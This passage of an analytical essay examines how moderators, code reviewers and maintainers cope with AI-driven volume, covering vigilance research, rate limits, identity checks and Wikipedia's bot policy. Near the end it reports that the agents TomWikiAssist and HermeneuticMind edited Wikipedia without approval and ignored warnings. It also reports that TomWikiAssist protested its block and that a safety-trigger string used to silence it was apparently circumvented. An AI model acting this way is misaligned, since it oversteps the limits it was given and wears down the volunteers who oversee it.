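A reviewer can miss more harmful posts because of lower sensitivity, which makes them worse at telling harmful posts from acceptable ones, or because of a stricter criterion, which makes them demand more evidence before flagging anything. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) write in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that research has consistently found the stricter criterion to be the main cause.

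The standard model shows how this works. Each post gives the reviewer an impression of how harmful it is. The impressions vary around 0 for acceptable posts and around d′ for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The reviewer flags a post if the impression exceeds a threshold k. The share of harmful posts missed is then Φ(k − d′), and the share of acceptable posts wrongly flagged is 1 − Φ(k), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If d′ is 3, raising the threshold from 1.52 to 2.48 produces the same increase in misses that Wolfe and colleagues found. For 10,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful, the results are:

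| Threshold | Harmful posts missed | Acceptable posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.52 | 7 | about 640 |
| 2.48 | 30 | about 65 |

The stricter reviewer misses 23 more harmful posts but makes far fewer mistakes overall. Raising the threshold for flagging is therefore reasonable given the odds that a post is harmful, unless missing a threat matters much more than wrongly flagging a joke.

Inattention may also play a part. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. A reviewer who has stopped concentrating needs a break more than a reminder of what to look for.

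A flood can make serious violations a smaller share of the queue even if their number stays the same. If a forum's usual queue of 1,000 posts contains ten threats, adding 9,000 spam posts reduces the threats from 1% of the queue to 0.1%. Because most of the queue now breaks the rules, moderators may well become quicker to remove posts in general, but the game suggests that they would still overlook the threats.

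Caruso and colleagues describe several tasks in which people missed more rare targets only when they were told after each decision whether it was right. Without feedback, people sorting items into categories sometimes broadened what they counted as a target. Moderators hear mostly about their false positives, so they will probably become more reluctant to remove posts.

The effect is hard to prevent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more targets, and it also increased false alarms. In another experiment, letting people correct their last answer reduced misses, but *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports that this helped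 only marginally when the search was difficult. A forum could copy the bursts by occasionally giving moderators a batch of old cases with known answers, provided it also watched for extra wrongful removals.

### Long sessions

Laboratory research on long watches began with Norman Mackworth in 1948. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, recount that his subjects detected fewer brief, occasional signals after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call, or feedback on their performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

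*Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% during 30 minutes of a monotonous task. About half of the decline typically comes in the first 15 minutes, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*.

Psychologists still disagree about why people miss more targets the longer they watch for them (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026, in *Advances in vigilance research*). In a 1960s experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger. Over time, they reported fewer real targets and raised fewer false alarms, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, stayed the same. Other experiments found that sensitivity fell, especially when items came quickly. People may also stop looking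 at the display for a while.

These results only partly apply to moderation. In a vigilance experiment, a signal disappears if nobody notices it, but a post stays on the screen until the moderator decides. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for doctors who examine scans. Reddit's volunteers also usually clear their queue in under ten minutes, which is too short for performance to decline much. The research is more relevant to a team that spends hours recovering from a flood of posts.

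The rare-target experiments are closer to moderation because the images stay visible. But their subjects were members of the public, radiologists and airport screeners, and every image had a right answer. Moderators often notice the offending sentence immediately and then have to decide whether it is a joke. Filters and user reports also make violations much more common in the queue than on the site as a whole. The effect probably runs in the same direction in moderation, but there is little reason to expect the same percentages.

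### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. It is uncertain how much of this increase AI caused, but all of it added to reviewers' workload.

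The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. On average, each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
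| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests had tripled, so careful review increased even though its share fell. Reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, roughly in line with the 1.5-fold increase in people. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, and most of their additional reviews were approvals without comments. But the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The company seems to have gotten a fairly fixed amount of careful review from each person and handled the rest with software and quick approvals.

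A reviewer may read a change closely, find nothing wrong, and approve it without comment, so a silent approval doesn't prove carelessness. Late in the study, the company also deliberately sent some changes through automated approval. The figures show that people looked at a smaller share of the code, but not how often a tired reviewer approved something that a rested one would have rejected.

Reviews that did include comments became slower. Before the surge, about a tenth of these pull requests took longer than 63 hours from first commit to merging. The cutoff for the slowest tenth peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those made with AI took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

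The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. But it is weak evidence that human review stayed effective, because human review had clearly become thinner. If quality stayed the same anyway, either automated reviewers and tests were catching the defects, or much of the earlier human review had been finding little that mattered.

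Counting reverts can also miss damage. Someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change, and developers often write a fix instead, particularly once other code depends on the faulty part. Code that works but is hard to maintain may cause no trouble for years. He et al. acknowledge that their measures don't capture incidents, maintainability or many defects.

The researchers' figures for bug fixes are mixed. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the week or two after merging AI-written code. But they estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, bug fixes per developer had grown to 2.6 times the earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether developers were repairing old faults, which would be an improvement, or new ones. Records that link each fix to the change that caused the bug would help settle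 this.

The evidence from open-source projects is less consistent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and this rate hardly changed after agents arrived. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but the gap vanished when the analysis weighted results by contributor rather than by pull request, so a few prolific people may explain it. Among contributors whom the paper calls fleet operators, the rate was below 30%, but it had already been only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use.

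*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects closed most pull requests that people and AI made together without any explicit review. Changes from people with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than changes from core members, which may be partly because the tasks were small and routine.

### Better reports and more of them at curl

Volunteers and small teams can't always pass work to automated reviewers. In September 2025, the curl project's security team had seven members and received three or four reports a week. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that assessing a report took anywhere from hours to several days and usually involved several people.

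Junk reports were the main problem that winter. In January 2026, curl's bug bounty program received seven reports within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. LWN, a Linux news site, reported that Stenberg had already asked people to declare their use of AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He had also tried banning and publicly shaming offenders before he ended the bounty.

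The improvement Stenberg described in April was still present in October, when he wrote *ignore the slop*. Reports now also often include working demonstrations of the problem, which used to be difficult for reporters to produce.

But the reports kept coming faster. *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026* describes a stretch of several days with about ten new reports a day. If each took only four hours to assess, they would require 40 hours of work a day, enough to occupy five people full-time, compared with about 14 hours a week at the September 2025 rate.

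The curl team first responded by announcing, in *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026), that it would take no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August. The pause gave people a rest, but reports of flaws found in July had to wait.

In October the curl team started putting reports of low or medium severity on a public page, where outsiders could help. Stenberg (2026) explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that all the key maintainers felt overloaded. He expected the change to spread the work among more people, but not to reduce the work per report. The most serious reports stay private because publishing them gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw.

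Stenberg also decided to reject more reports of flaws that hurt no real users. Reviewers may drift towards a stricter criterion, in the psychologists' sense, without noticing, but the team adopted this one deliberately and announced it, so others can argue with it.

### Relying on a machine's suggestion

People over-rely on a machine when they accept its judgement without checking it enough. They may act on a wrong suggestion, or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. He and colleagues cite warnings from automation research that over-reliance becomes more likely when people can't keep up with what they supervise. The silent approvals at their company fit that pattern, but haste or easy changes could also have produced them.

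Over-reliance can cancel the benefit of having two reviewers. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80 of every 100 faulty changes, and a person reading independently catches 70% of any faults. Used together, they miss six. If the person approves whatever the AI passes, they miss at least 20. (The figures are invented, and real reviewers probably miss some of the same faults, which would make the benefit of a second one smaller.)

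On 5 November 2026, curl's maintainers received 45 machine-generated vulnerability reports at once from OSS-Scanner, a service run by the AI company Anthropic that the project had joined voluntarily. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, wrote that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found no problem in three. The fix proposed in the remaining report would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

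Of the scanner's 45 findings, 41 were real faults, but it rated their importance poorly. Maintainers who trusted its labels would have treated 40 other findings as vulnerabilities. The team's new, stricter standard explains some of the disagreement, because the team might have accepted a few of the 36 a year earlier.

Stenberg released the findings to his colleagues over several days to soften the impact. This probably protected the quality of their decisions, but he has no similar batch reviewed in a rush for comparison. Despite the staggered release, 11 of the reported bugs were still unfixed on 18 November.

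### Exhausted reviewers and wrongly accused members

Stenberg earns his living from curl, but the work still strained him. In *The pressure*, he wrote that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time, and that a list of possible security flaws outside the team's control "takes a mental toll". He thought he might soon have to work less. If he cut his week from 50 hours to 40, curl would lose a fifth of its lead developer's time while reports were still increasing.

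Volunteer moderators have less support. Gilbert calls the work "stressful, unsupported, and profoundly un-fun", though she gives no figures for how many hours moderators work or how many quit. She is more specific about the harm to members when moderators judge wrongly.

On AskHistorians, members increasingly accuse each other of being AI or using it. Gilbert writes that the accused are rarely bots and often people with expertise; one was a famous historian. They are also often people learning English, especially from former Commonwealth countries, or people with disabilities. Moderators have banned real people by mistake too, and Gilbert has seen members withdraw from the community after moderators wrongly flagged their writing.

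Even fairly accurate moderators will wrongly accuse many people if most members are innocent. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 answers come from AI, which matches the 5% that Gilbert gives for Reddit. Moderators who catch 80% of these and wrongly flag 5% of human answers will remove 40 AI answers and about 48 human ones. If haste doubles their error rate on human answers, they will wrongly accuse 95 people while catching the same 40 AI answers. Each of the 95 may leave or file an appeal, which adds to the queue.

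## How far do rate limits keep volume within what moderators can handle?

A rate limit caps how many actions an account, address or operator may take in a given time. It treats people and programs alike, so moderators can use it without accusing anyone of being a program. But it blocks good posts along with bad ones, and it keeps moderators from falling behind only if the total volume it allows is within their capacity.

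### The token bucket

Many online services enforce rate limits with a token bucket. Each account can hold up to b tokens and gains new ones at a rate r. When an account tries to post, the server first adds the tokens it has gained since its last attempt, up to the limit of b. If the account then has at least one token, the server subtracts one and accepts the post. Otherwise it refuses the post or holds it until the next token arrives. For each account, the server needs to store only the number of tokens left and the time of the last update.

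Suppose a forum's buckets hold five tokens and gain one every ten minutes. A member who has been away all day can answer five people at once, but must then wait ten minutes before each further reply. In the first hour the member can post at most 5 + 6 = 11 times. An account whose bucket holds b tokens and refills at rate r can take at most b + rt actions in time t, because it starts with no more than b tokens and gains no more than rt. The bucket size matters most in a sudden burst, but over a day or a month the total depends mostly on the refill rate.

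Counting posts per calendar day is simpler than using a token bucket, but it allows bursts around midnight. Under a limit of 48 a day, a script can send 48 posts just before midnight and 48 just after. If each post instead uses a token from a bucket that holds one and gains one every half hour, the script can send about as many posts per day, but never two within half an hour.

Limiting the number of posts doesn't limit the work of reviewing them, since members can respond by writing longer ones. A forum could count an essay as ten short comments, so that the limit roughly matches reviewing time.

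### How many accounts can ten moderators handle?

The token bucket limits each account separately, but moderators have to review the combined posts from all accounts. Suppose ten moderators can together clear 20 posts a minute and each account may post once every 30 minutes. If every account uses its full allowance, 600 active accounts fill the moderators' capacity. To keep utilisation at 75%, the forum could have only 450 active accounts.

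Larger buckets allow larger bursts. If each of those 450 accounts has saved up five tokens, together they can send 2,250 posts at once and then 15 a minute. The moderators would need seven and a half hours to catch up, even though no account had exceeded its limit.

Jiang and colleagues counted 12,684 accounts that had posted or created a community on Moltbook by the end of January 2026. If each account posted once every 30 minutes, together they would produce about 423 posts a minute, 21 times the 20 a minute that the ten moderators can clear. To bring the maximum down to 20, Moltbook would have had to make each account wait more than ten hours between posts.

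Traffic is usually far below the maximum that rate limits allow. Moltbook averaged about 25 posts a minute on 31 January, even with the spam. People rarely use their full allowance, because they sleep and have other things to do. Agents that wake on a schedule could all use theirs, so a limit that works well for people may be much too high for agents.

### Why didn't Moltbook's limits stop the flood?

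A copy of Moltbook's instructions on Smithery, a directory of tools for AI agents, limits each account to one post every 30 minutes, 50 comments an hour and 100 API requests a minute. At the maximum comment rate, 24 accounts would fill the ten moderators' capacity.

The account that sent 4,999 posts in a minute on 31 January broke both the request limit and the posting limit, so the server evidently enforced neither against it. Moltbook did enforce some limits on programs that downloaded data. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which collected posts until 29 March, reports a cap of about 100 requests a minute.

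Enforcement would have stopped that flood, but not necessarily the larger surge in February. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) gives a total of 371,085 posts for 9 February, or 258 a minute. An account that posts every half hour can send 48 a day, so 7,731 accounts could have produced the whole surge without breaking the limit. Two days later the site had 33,790 active agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded a much lower peak of 148,897 posts in a day, but about 3,100 accounts could have sent that many within the limit. (The stricter first-day limit that began on 8 February would raise both numbers if many of the accounts were new.)

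The overload continued after the surge. By 29 March, Moltbook reported 2.36 million posts and 14.28 million comments in total. That averages about 190 posts and comments a minute over two months, more than nine times what the ten moderators could clear.

### Accounts, addresses, operators and the whole space

A site can limit posts by something other than the account, such as the internet address. If the limit is two posts an hour per address, a spammer who runs 100 accounts from ten addresses can make 20 posts an hour, rather than the 200 that the same limit per account would allow. But a university whose 300 members share one address can make only two posts an hour in total.

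| Two posts an hour for each | Spammer's maximum per hour | University's maximum per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Account | 200 | 600 |
| Address | 20 | 2 |
| Operator | 2 | 600 |

A limit per address cuts the spammer's output by 90% but nearly silences the university. A spammer can also get more addresses. *Tracking and Quantifying Censorship on a Chinese Microblogging Site* (2012) reports that Weibo appeared to limit data requests by both user and address. The researchers needed to check 3,500 users' posts once a minute to see how quickly they were deleted, so they spread their requests over about 300 connections through Tor, a network that hides users' addresses. They added that other proxies were easy to find. Weibo's limits applied to reading, but spammers can spread their posts across addresses in the same way.

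Counting by operator gives the best result in the table, but the site has to know which accounts share an operator, and operators of Sybil accounts try to hide this. A company that hosts the agents, such as iLands, has an advantage because it can see which agents belong to which user.

Of these limits, only a cap on the whole space guarantees a maximum total. If a forum accepts no more than 20 posts a minute, its ten moderators can never fall further behind. But suppose a flood brings 85 posts a minute on top of the usual 15. If the server accepts posts at random until it reaches the cap, only three of the 15 ordinary posts get through each minute. The queue looks normal even though most of the accepted posts come from the flood. Adding a limit per account would help, unless the flood came from many accounts.

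### arXiv's cap of two papers a month

arXiv's cap shows what happens when a limit per person meets a growing number of people. Since 1 October 2026, each submitter may send two papers per calendar month and have no more than three active submissions at any time, across all subjects. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators restricted the few people who were well above it. With AI, that limit is no longer clear. Boboris called the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

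arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The last figure also brought almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a relatively small share of authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. Moderators could already restrict such authors at their own discretion, but a general cap saves them from having to decide each case.

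Submissions to a preprint server rose to a record 42,152 in October despite a limit per submitter, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Such a limit doesn't cap the total number of submissions, because 21,076 people sending two papers each would reach that total.

The cap can work as intended while total submissions still rise. Suppose 34,000 people submit one paper each in September and 600 people submit ten each, for a total of 40,000. The cap cuts the second group's papers from 6,000 to 1,200. If the number of people submitting one paper then grows by 20%, to 40,800, the new total is 42,000. Moderators have more papers to check, though perhaps fewer of the kind Dietterich complained about.

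The cap may have reduced submissions even though October's total was 4.4% above September's. Submissions follow the academic calendar, and two years earlier they rose by about a sixth between the same months, to roughly 24,000. The same growth in 2026 would have brought October's total to about 47,000. One earlier year is weak evidence, and some authors may have hurried to submit before the cap began, though arXiv announced it only on the day it took effect. Waiting times and support tickets would be a better test, since the cap was meant to save moderators' time.

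arXiv's cap of two papers a month counts only the person who submits a paper, not its co-authors. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around it by having different members submit. Five people can submit ten papers a month without exceeding the cap. Counting every author would prevent this, but a student's only paper could then be blocked because a senior co-author was already on two others that month.

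Unlike the monthly cap, the limit of three active submissions restricts people more when moderators work slowly. By Little's law, someone who always has three papers under review can submit three per review period. If each review takes ten days, that allows nine papers a month, so the monthly cap is stricter. The active limit becomes stricter only when reviews take more than about 45 days. It has little effect in normal times but would slow prolific submitters further if the backlog became severe.

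### Who pays for the cap?

Some prolific authors told Times Higher Education that there were explanations for their output. Avasthi (2026), who favours sharing research early, argues that if a small share of authors causes the trouble, arXiv should restrict those authors. Instead, the cap applies in every subject, although submissions in arXiv's AI category had grown more than sixfold in two years while the total had doubled. Avasthi's examples of people the cap could hold back are a lab that has three papers ready after two years of work and a student who wants to post several thesis chapters.

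The lab could ask a second member to submit the third paper, as arXiv suggests, so the cap would inconvenience it only slightly. The student may have no co-author and would then have to wait until the next month. A paper mill, which produces papers for sale, can rotate submitters as easily as the lab can. The cap is therefore hardest on people who work alone, including the student and probably some of the careless authors it is meant to limit.

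Rejected papers also count towards the cap, which makes sense for protecting moderators, since they spend time on those papers too. But a mistaken rejection uses up half of the author's monthly allowance. Avasthi fears that authors will hold back unusual or unfinished work, while arXiv hopes they will send only their strongest papers. Both could happen, and submission counts alone would not show which was more common.

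A cap aimed at authors with many rejected papers would answer much of this complaint. But it would take more work to run, because moderators would have to review the bad papers before the limit applied, and the authors could then ask someone else to submit.

### Slow modes

Chat services let moderators switch on slow mode, which makes each member wait a set time between messages, as with a token bucket that holds one token. On Discord, the wait can be from a few seconds to six hours, and moderators are exempt.

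Slow mode works against a few accounts that post a lot. A 30-second wait would have cut the 4,999 posts one Moltbook account sent in a minute to two or three. The same wait would hardly have affected the Twitch hate raids, because slow mode lets each account's first message through. The median raid, with 36 messages from 32 bots, would have lost about four messages.

In a 2017 paper, Joseph Seering, Robert Kraut and Laura Dabbish analysed millions of Twitch messages and found that restrictive chat modes discouraged spam, while bans discouraged a wider range of bad behaviour. The paper is limited evidence of how slow mode would perform against a large group of bots, because slow mode was only one of the modes they studied and the paper predates the 2021 raids.

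Slow mode also slows ordinary conversation. If 200 people in a live chat each send a message every 30 seconds, they produce 400 messages a minute. Ten moderators can check 20 a minute, so each person would have to wait ten minutes between messages, which is too long to hold a conversation. Forums can accept longer waits, as NoSleep did for new stories, because readers can still comment in the meantime.

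### Closing the doors

The strictest rate limits block some users from posting or joining at all. Twitch's Shield Mode lets a streamer prepare a set of restrictions, such as allowing only followers to chat, and switch them all on at once. Discord servers can pause invitations during a raid so that nobody new joins. On GitHub, which hosts code, maintainers can restrict comments and pull requests to accounts more than a day old, previous contributors, or the project's own collaborators. GitHub's restrictions last between 24 hours and six months.

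Most of these measures exclude newcomers but not regular members. They work well against a script that opens accounts in bulk, but an operator who prepared accounts months earlier can get past an account-age requirement. They also have to be in place quickly, because a streamer who takes 20 seconds to react to a 16-second raid can only prevent later ones.

Closing a forum completely gives moderators time to clear a backlog, but it reduces their work only to the extent that people give up on posting or go elsewhere. In the earlier example, ten moderators clear a flood of 5,000 posts in 1,000 minutes if ordinary posts keep arriving at 15 a minute, and in 250 minutes if none do. If the forum closes for those 250 minutes, members hold back 3,750 posts. If all of these arrive when it reopens, clearing them alongside new posts takes another 750 minutes, so recovery still takes 1,000 minutes in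 total. If half of them never arrive, recovery takes 625 minutes.

SocArXiv stopped accepting most papers about AI, partly because it wanted some of them to go elsewhere. It still accepted some empirical research on AI in society, which Cohen says moderators considered case by case. When a platform closes a single topic, moderators therefore still have to decide which papers belong to it.

The best-known complete closure was at *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that pays for stories and accepts them from anyone. Its editor, Neil Clarke, closed submissions on 20 February 2023, after the magazine had received about 500 machine-written stories and 700 genuine ones that month. Clarke said that many of the senders seemed to be following online advice about making easy money with AI. A limit per person would have done little because so many different people were submitting.

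Submissions reopened about three weeks later. If writers kept submitting at the same pace, the closure delayed or turned away about 700 genuine stories. A magazine can bear this for a few weeks, but it depends on new writers, and Clarke worried that more permanent barriers would most hurt beginners and authors in other countries. The closure also gave the magazine time to improve its defences, which may have helped more than the pause itself.

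### Useful bots

Rate limits can also hinder programs that help moderators. ClueBot NG made about 2,000 reverts a day on Wikipedia in its early years. Under a limit of one action every half hour, it could have made only 48 a day, and volunteers would have had to do nearly all the rest. A wiki can exempt such a bot, but then the limit won't slow the damage if the bot malfunctions or someone steals its password.

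Limits on reading cause trouble too, because useful programs often need to download a lot. Universities and institutes use software to collect their researchers' papers from arXiv. In May 2026, Montgomery (2026), of the Perimeter Institute, a physics research centre in Canada, asked arXiv for a higher limit after throttling had suspended the institute's collection. A month later, arXiv's programming interface was slow for several days and refused some requests too soon. Maltzan (2026), in *Rate limit issue*, apologised and explained that traffic had risen and that arXiv had limited the new traffic responsible.

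A moderation bot has to read posts at least as fast as they appear. The collector behind *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* fetched up to 50 posts every two minutes, or up to 36,000 a day. On 9 February it captured fewer than a tenth of the new posts. A moderation bot on the same schedule would have missed more than nine-tenths of them, however accurately it judged the posts it fetched.

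## Can approval and identity checks control who may act?

A cap on each account restrains an operator only if opening more accounts is difficult. On the forum with ten moderators, 450 accounts that each post every half hour take up 75% of the team's time. One person with 150 more accounts can take up the rest without exceeding the cap on any of them.

In a Sybil attack, one operator controls many accounts that appear to belong to different people. The name comes from a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. The attack's severity depends mainly on how easy it is to create another account. On many forums that takes only an email address and a minute of typing, and a script can supply both.

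### Making accounts and posts cost more

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. AI models can solve more and more of these puzzles, which was a weakness of the CAPTCHA Moltbook added. An operator can also pay people to solve them. If a solving service charges $2 per 1,000 puzzles, the 150 extra accounts cost 30 cents. CAPTCHAs also take up every honest newcomer's time, and a picture puzzle may keep a blind person out entirely.

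Some sites charge money instead. The discussion site MetaFilter has long asked new members for a one-time payment of $5. A fee deters spammers only if spam costs more to send than it earns, and with an entry fee, the cost of each post depends on how long the account survives. A $5 fee works out to $5 per post if a moderator bans the account after its first post, but only a tenth of a cent if the account sends 5,000 posts before the ban. Entry fees therefore deter spammers least when moderators are already behind. Charging for each post avoids this problem, but any charge shuts out people without a bank card and is hardest on those with little money.

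In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring an email sender's computer to solve a small problem for each message, with an answer the recipient's computer could check almost instantly. Suppose a forum required ten seconds of processor time per post. A member who posts five times a day would hardly notice, but a rented machine with 64 processor cores could still send about 553,000 posts a day. To limit that one machine to the five extra posts a minute that the ten moderators can review, the forum would have to require nearly 13 minutes of processor time per post. A much lower requirement would already drive away members with old phones.

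Proof of personhood aims to give each person exactly one credential, for example by checking a passport or scanning an iris. If the forum then limits each person instead of each account, the operator with 150 accounts gets a single allowance. This works only if the issuer can detect when someone applies twice and people don't sell or lend their credentials. The check also doesn't show who writes the posts, since a verified person can hand the account to an agent. People without papers can't pass a document check, and others have good reasons to refuse one, such as a member who writes under a false name about an abusive partner. Some designs let people prove that they hold a credential without showing which one, but the issuer still has to examine each person once.

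With an agent identifier, the operator declares that a program is acting instead of proving that a person is. The company that hosts an agent could sign its requests with a cryptographic key, which would let a site recognise all of one customer's agents. A moderator could then limit or block the operator once instead of handling 150 accounts separately. Honest operators would presumably cooperate, but on a site that people also use, an agent without an identifier can pose as a person. Identifiers therefore can't exclude dishonest operators unless the site also checks its human members. A site that required identifiers would also shut out hobbyists who run open-source agents on their own computers, because they have no host to sign for them.

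An identifier is also only as reliable as the check on the operator behind it, as the mostly blank X accounts linked to Moltbook's agents suggest.

### How Wikipedia approves bots

English Wikipedia has tied programs to responsible people since long before AI agents existed. Under its bot policy, someone who wants to run a bot first applies, explaining exactly what it will do, how fast it will run and why other editors want the job done. Applicants should be editors in good standing with experience in that kind of task. The Bot Approvals Group, made up of experienced volunteers, then usually allows a short trial, during which the operator reviews the bot's edits and fixes any mistakes. Other editors can comment before the group decides. A completely new task usually needs another application.

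The bot edits from its own account, normally with "Bot" in the name, and the account's page identifies the operator. The operator must answer complaints and repair any damage. A bot should have explicit approval before making more than 20 edits a minute, and it should do non-urgent work slowly enough for people to review. Many bots have a stop button that other editors can use. Administrators can block an unapproved bot without warning, as well as an approved one that strays from its task.

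Approving bots in advance saves a lot of reviewing. A bot that makes 20 edits a minute around the clock makes 28,800 a day, and checking them at 30 seconds each would take 240 hours. On Wikipedia, volunteers judge a bot's task once, and the approved bot's edits are then hidden from the default list of recent changes so that patrollers can skip them. In *Bot policy/Archive 23* (2008), an archived discussion from the policy's talk page, an editor put the typical trial at 50 or 100 edits, which one person could check in less than an hour at that rate.

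A trial of that size can miss rare faults. If a bot damages one page in 100, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 edits without a mistake. At the maximum speed the policy allows, it would then damage 288 pages a day. The speed limit helps only if somebody is watching the bot's edits. The 2008 discussion began because an editor checked his watchlist one morning and found that a malfunctioning bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours, or about eight a minute, which is less than half the rate the policy now allows.

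AI agents fit this system badly. The policy generally forbids unsupervised bots to make changes that depend on context, even spelling corrections, and nearly everything an AI agent might add to an article depends on context. The policy makes exceptions for some tasks, such as reverting vandalism, if the community accepts the rate of false positives. A trial is also weaker evidence about an agent, because the operator can switch to a new model afterwards. The policy lets operators make small changes without asking again, and replacing the model may look like a small change but affect every edit.

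### AI agents on Wikipedia in 2026

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and forecasting, and created several new ones. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account then disclosed that it was an AI agent built with Anthropic's Claude and OpenClaw. An editor silenced the agent by posting a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features, and another editor blocked the account.

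Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked what its purpose had been. Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk page, and the agent replied at length, naming its supposed operator. An editor tried the string again, but this time it had no effect, apparently because the operator had changed the code. The agent then posted a formal complaint about the editors' conduct, and Wikipedia removed its access to the talk page too.

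The agent caused more trouble on its talk page than in the encyclopedia. Blocking it was quick, but several people had to spend time dealing with its replies. Wikipedia's bot policy has a sensible rule that operators should not use a bot's account to respond to messages about the bot. This problem rarely comes up with scripts, but an agent can keep arguing for as long as anyone answers.

Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* reports that the agent conceded on its blog that it "hadn't filed for approval" and called the block fair. The agent also claimed that it had instructions to edit Wikipedia but chose the articles itself, and that nobody approved its changes. Text from a language model is poor evidence of how its operator set it up, and for the same reason nobody knew whether the name it gave for its operator was right. Wikipedia strictly forbids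 editors to reveal one another's identities, and it was unclear who would be to blame for publishing the name. An operator who applies for approval avoids this problem by disclosing the connection voluntarily.

On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was making AI-written edits to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It connected through home internet addresses, which made it hard to block by address. An administrator blocked the account.

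Some editors argued that the existing rules already covered agents. Others replied that the rules on bot-like editing were about speed and volume, and an agent can edit at a human pace, as TomWikiAssist did. The bot policy requires approval for automated edits at any speed, so administrators were entitled to block the account. But volunteers usually notice an unapproved bot because it edits too fast, and in this case they had only the prose as evidence.

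Wikipedia's editors then tightened the rules on the text itself. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that editors "were being overwhelmed" as more and more reports to administrators concerned language models. The previous guideline had barred only using models to create whole articles from scratch. On 20 March editors accepted Wikipedia's stricter guideline on writing articles with large language models, which prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content, with a few exceptions. For instance, people may still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and use some of them after checking. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the change, was thinking of agents as well as people. "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day," Lebleu said in Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*.

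A less publicised rule may matter more for moderation capacity. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets editors undo a series of contributions without reviewing each one, once a discussion has established that the user has a history of AI use. The edits must match the timing and pattern of others that are very likely AI-generated, and a blocked user must first get time to appeal, usually about a week. Editors can also propose deleting pages that the user wrote more or less alone. If nobody objects within five days, an uninvolved administrator checks that the case meets the requirements and deletes the page.

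Suppose such an account has made 200 edits, and checking the sources for each takes ten minutes. Reviewing them all would take 33 hours, while reverting them at ten seconds each would take 33 minutes. Anyone may restore an edit, but they must first check its content and sources, and they take responsibility for it. The rule moves the work from the people who clean up to the people who want to keep the text. If 40 of the 200 edits were good, most of those would probably never be restored, because someone would have to find them first.

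In AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales says agents could alert editors to news they would otherwise miss, but "you can't really trust it enough" to let AI edit articles directly. Volunteers would still have to read the alerts, though they can ignore an alert more safely than an edit.

### Barring the newest accounts from creating articles

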